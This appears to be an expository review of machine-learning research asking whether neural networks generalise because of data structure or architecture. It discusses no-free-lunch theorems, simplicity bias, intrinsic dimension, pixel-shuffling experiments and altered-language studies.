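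They prove a version of the theorem that makes the role of compression explicit. On 50,000 inputs with random labels from ten classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. With 99% probability, no classifier that a 1,000-byte program can describe has a loss below about 2.19 (ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language). A classifier can do better only if its description is long enough to store many of the labels.

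Another version, in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, doesn't average over tasks. It states that every learner has some task on which it does badly with high probability while another learner succeeds. This doesn't imply that the tasks people care about are hard either.

The theorem doesn't support giving all the credit to either the data or the architecture. A learner must prefer some functions over others, and the preference helps only if the data match it. The theorem does support the claim that low error on new examples can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the data, but it doesn't show which assumptions are true of photographs or text.

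A network can learn part of its preference from the examples. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise, on targets that depend on a few unknown directions of Gaussian inputs. In the long run the hidden weights gather around those directions, and the prediction error with $N$ examples is about $Md/N$ for $M$ directions in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. For $d=1{,}000$, ten directions and a million examples, that is about 1%. The directions don't have to be built into the network beforehand, but its activation has to match the target's link function. The result applies to the end of training and doesn't cover how many steps it takes to get there.

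### A built-in preference for simple functions

If untrained networks were strongly biased toward simple functions, this could explain why one method works on so many tasks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on functions of seven bits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how far a standard compression method shortens its list of 128 outputs.

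The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a function chosen at random is almost certainly complicated. But a network with random weights computes any one function of complexity $K$ with a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$ at best. These effects nearly cancel, so random networks produce simple and complicated functions about equally often. This requires the two rates to match closely. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, functions with $K=120$ would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions with $K=20$.

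Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions without changing the data, the architecture or the optimizer. They raised the standard deviation of the starting weights in a ten-layer tanh network from 1 to 8, which made complicated functions much more likely. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the training error was zero and tested them on the rest. The network with the smaller starting weights made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complicated ones. Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but the number of functions grows with complexity fast enough to outweigh this preference.

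The experiment varied both the learner and the target, so it is unusually informative about whether the data or the architecture deserves the credit. Simple targets were easy only for learners with a strong preference for simplicity, which did not help on other targets. The results on images were similar. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures made more errors when they had larger starting weights or more layers. When Mingard and colleagues randomised a quarter or half of the digits' labels, the advantage of the network with smaller starting weights shrank.

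Goldblum and colleagues argue that one such preference, for simplicity, works for many kinds of data. They turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays, into small pictures with one pixel per column and trained a convolutional network on them. The network did well on new rows, although nothing about these pictures suits a network designed for photographs. Most of its accuracy could be guaranteed from only the training error and how far the trained network can be compressed. Decision trees can still have an advantage on tables, because a general preference for simplicity accounts for much of the accuracy and a better match to tables adds more.

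Language models also show a preference for simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, ... from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. Trained models could have learned this from their text, so the researchers also sampled sequences of ten symbols from GPT-2 models with random weights. Repetitive sequences were still far more likely than irregular ones. Because these models were untrained, the preference must come from the architecture and the starting weights.

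Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that choosing an architecture takes little data. Suppose someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best. With 99% probability, that model's error on new examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. Picking one of 100 million models takes only 27 bits of information, so the choice of a standard architecture can't contain much knowledge about a particular dataset.

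Simplicity has two problems as an explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data. The closest guarantees assume that simple functions fit the data in question, which is an assumption about the world.

The other problem is that simple functions can be very hard to train on. The parity of all the input bits can be described in a few words, and its outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, form the Thue–Morse sequence, which a very short program can print. Yet ordinary networks fail to learn parity at around 30 bits. The formula of Mingard and colleagues allows for this, because $2^{-K}$ is only an upper limit on the probability, and some simple functions can fall far below it. Anyone who calls the data "simple" therefore has to say which learner they are simple for.

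### Changing the data and keeping the network

The next experiments change a single property of the data, its intrinsic dimension. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated this dimension for images from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension $D$, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^D$. Their largest estimates were about 13 for handwritten digits, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 pixel values.

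They then varied the dimension directly by producing images with a generator network and fixing some of its inputs at zero. With more free inputs, a classifier needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images, which adds pixels but doesn't raise the intrinsic dimension, made little difference. The classifier network was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that data structure matters.

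The estimates of dimension are less certain. Kiani and colleagues used a different method and got between 66 and 120 for single classes of digits. Methods based on neighbours tend to give values that are too low, because at dimension 26 doubling the distance should multiply the number of neighbours by 67 million, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Low dimension also can't be the whole explanation, because Kiani and colleagues' winding curve has dimension one and is still hard to learn. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* adds that methods which don't learn their own representations often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks, although classical assumptions such as smoothness and low dimension would help them too.

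In 2022 Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt asked whether data alone can give a network a convolutional structure. They trained a small fully connected network to distinguish two classes of synthetic inputs that differed only in how far their correlations reached. The statistics were the same at every position, and the inputs had sharp edges, as photographs do. Each hidden unit's weights concentrated on a short stretch of the input, and different units covered different stretches, much like the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The localised weights did not appear when they replaced the inputs with Gaussian ones that had the same pairwise correlations.

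This result supports Batterman and Woodward more directly than the power law does, because here the higher-order structure changed what the network learned. It also shows that data can supply some of what an architecture usually does. On CIFAR-10, though, the data fall far short of replacing the architecture, as the 33-point gap between the fully connected and convolutional networks shows.

Goldt and Ingrosso, with Maria Refinetti, also studied the order in which networks learn the statistics of their inputs. In their simplest example, a single unit learns to separate two rectangular clouds of points. Expanding the gradient in powers of the input shows that the unit's boundary first depends only on the average of each cloud, then also on the covariances, and finally also on fourth-order statistics, which bring the boundary closest to the ideal line. Third-order statistics contribute nothing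 because the clouds are symmetric.

They found the same order in larger networks with artificial copies of CIFAR-10. Some copies kept only the mean and covariance of each class, and others matched the real images more closely. Early in training, networks trained on a simple copy did about as well on real images as networks trained on the real images, and the difference appeared later. Batterman and Woodward call these results somewhat preliminary. The results fit those on leap complexity, in which early terms of the target guide the search for later ones. They also mean that the properties of the data that matter change during training.

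### Changing the network and keeping the data

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way, in both training and testing, changes the pixels' arrangement but loses no information. Anyone who knows the shuffle can undo it.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change the average accuracy of a fully connected network with independent Gaussian starting weights. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so rearranging the pixels has the same effect as rearranging the weights, which doesn't change their distribution. Gradient steps preserve this equivalence, so a network that averages 52% on CIFAR-10 also averages 52% on the shuffled version.

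When an image's pixels are shuffled, each small patch that a convolutional network processes contains pixels from unrelated parts of the picture, and the network's accuracy on new images drops sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks can still fit shuffled training images perfectly, so the drop does not come from a failure to reduce the training loss.

Applying the same pixel shuffle to every image doesn't change the distances between images, and so doesn't change their intrinsic dimension. It also preserves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Neither low intrinsic dimension nor the power law of Levi and Oz can therefore explain why convolutional networks do so much better than fully connected ones on ordinary photographs. Convolutional networks do better because their connections match which pixels are neighbours.

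Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora proved in 2020 that matching the architecture to the data can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In their task, the inputs are $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. Any training method that is unaffected by rotating all the inputs, such as gradient descent on a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, or about a million for $d=1{,}000$. A convolutional network that squares its inputs and adds them up within each half has only a couple of parameters to learn, so a fixed number of examples is enough for any $d$.

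The data are identical for both networks, so the whole difference comes from the architecture. *The Structure Gap* (2026) uses gaps like this to argue that built-in structure is a form of information, which a learner without it must learn from examples. The gap may close with unlimited data, so the architecture deserves the most credit when data are scarce.

### Altered languages

One can run a similar experiment on text by altering a language and training the same model on both versions. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull prompted this experiment by claiming in 2023 that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. If so, the regularities of human language would explain little of the models' success.

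In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled the words. Others kept the word order but placed a marker for the verb's number and tense at a fixed distance after the verb, counted in words. No known language uses such a rule. The models learned these versions less well than English.

Later studies disagree. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families and found that it largely, but not perfectly, separated real languages from altered ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more alterations, and in most cases the model learned the altered version just as easily as the real one.

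Some alterations make text harder to predict for every learner. Putting ten different words in a fresh random order adds about 22 bits of unpredictability to a sentence, so the loss must rise whether or not the model suits the original language. Reversing every sentence adds none, because the total unpredictability of a sequence is the same in both directions. Only reversible alterations like this test whether the model suits the language, and the evidence from them is mixed. The experiments support the claim that data structure matters, but they don't show that transformers are specially suited to human languages.

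### Do different architectures learn the same function?

The best evidence that data matter more than architecture comes from comparing modern architectures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when researchers match the computation, the amount of data and the training recipe. Diffusion models built on the two architectures even turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

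However, these architectures all survived years of competition. When fully connected networks, which did not, are added to the comparison, architecture again has a large effect. The paper favours another explanation for the agreement, that the architectures may share the same inductive biases. The no-free-lunch argument supports this explanation, because the training images don't determine what a model should do with new noise, so there would be no reason to expect two models without a shared bias to agree.

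Datasets have also been selected. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the view that data contain simple patterns partly because people collect and standardise them so that uniform methods will work. On this view, people are partly responsible for the match between networks and data.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, takes the strongest position on the data side, arguing that the information a task provides limits progress more than model size or the choice of algorithm does. For example, testing a finished computer program returns one bit, pass or fail, while training on existing programs supplies the correct next symbol at every position. An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on pictures of sloping lines fits this view, because adding a label for each picture made a nearly impossible task easy for the same network. But the target $z^3-3z$ on Gaussian inputs is a counterexample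 to the general claim, because reusing each batch makes it far easier to learn without changing the task.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that the field needs both a theory of deep learning and a theory of data, in reply to the objection that it needs only a theory of data. Photographs and sound recordings share power-law spectra and structure at many scales, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law in many languages. These regularities partly explain why one method works on such different material. The paper lists two open questions. The first is which few statistics of natural data determine what a network learns. The second is whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity, such as the length of a program, the size of a circuit or the size of the weights.
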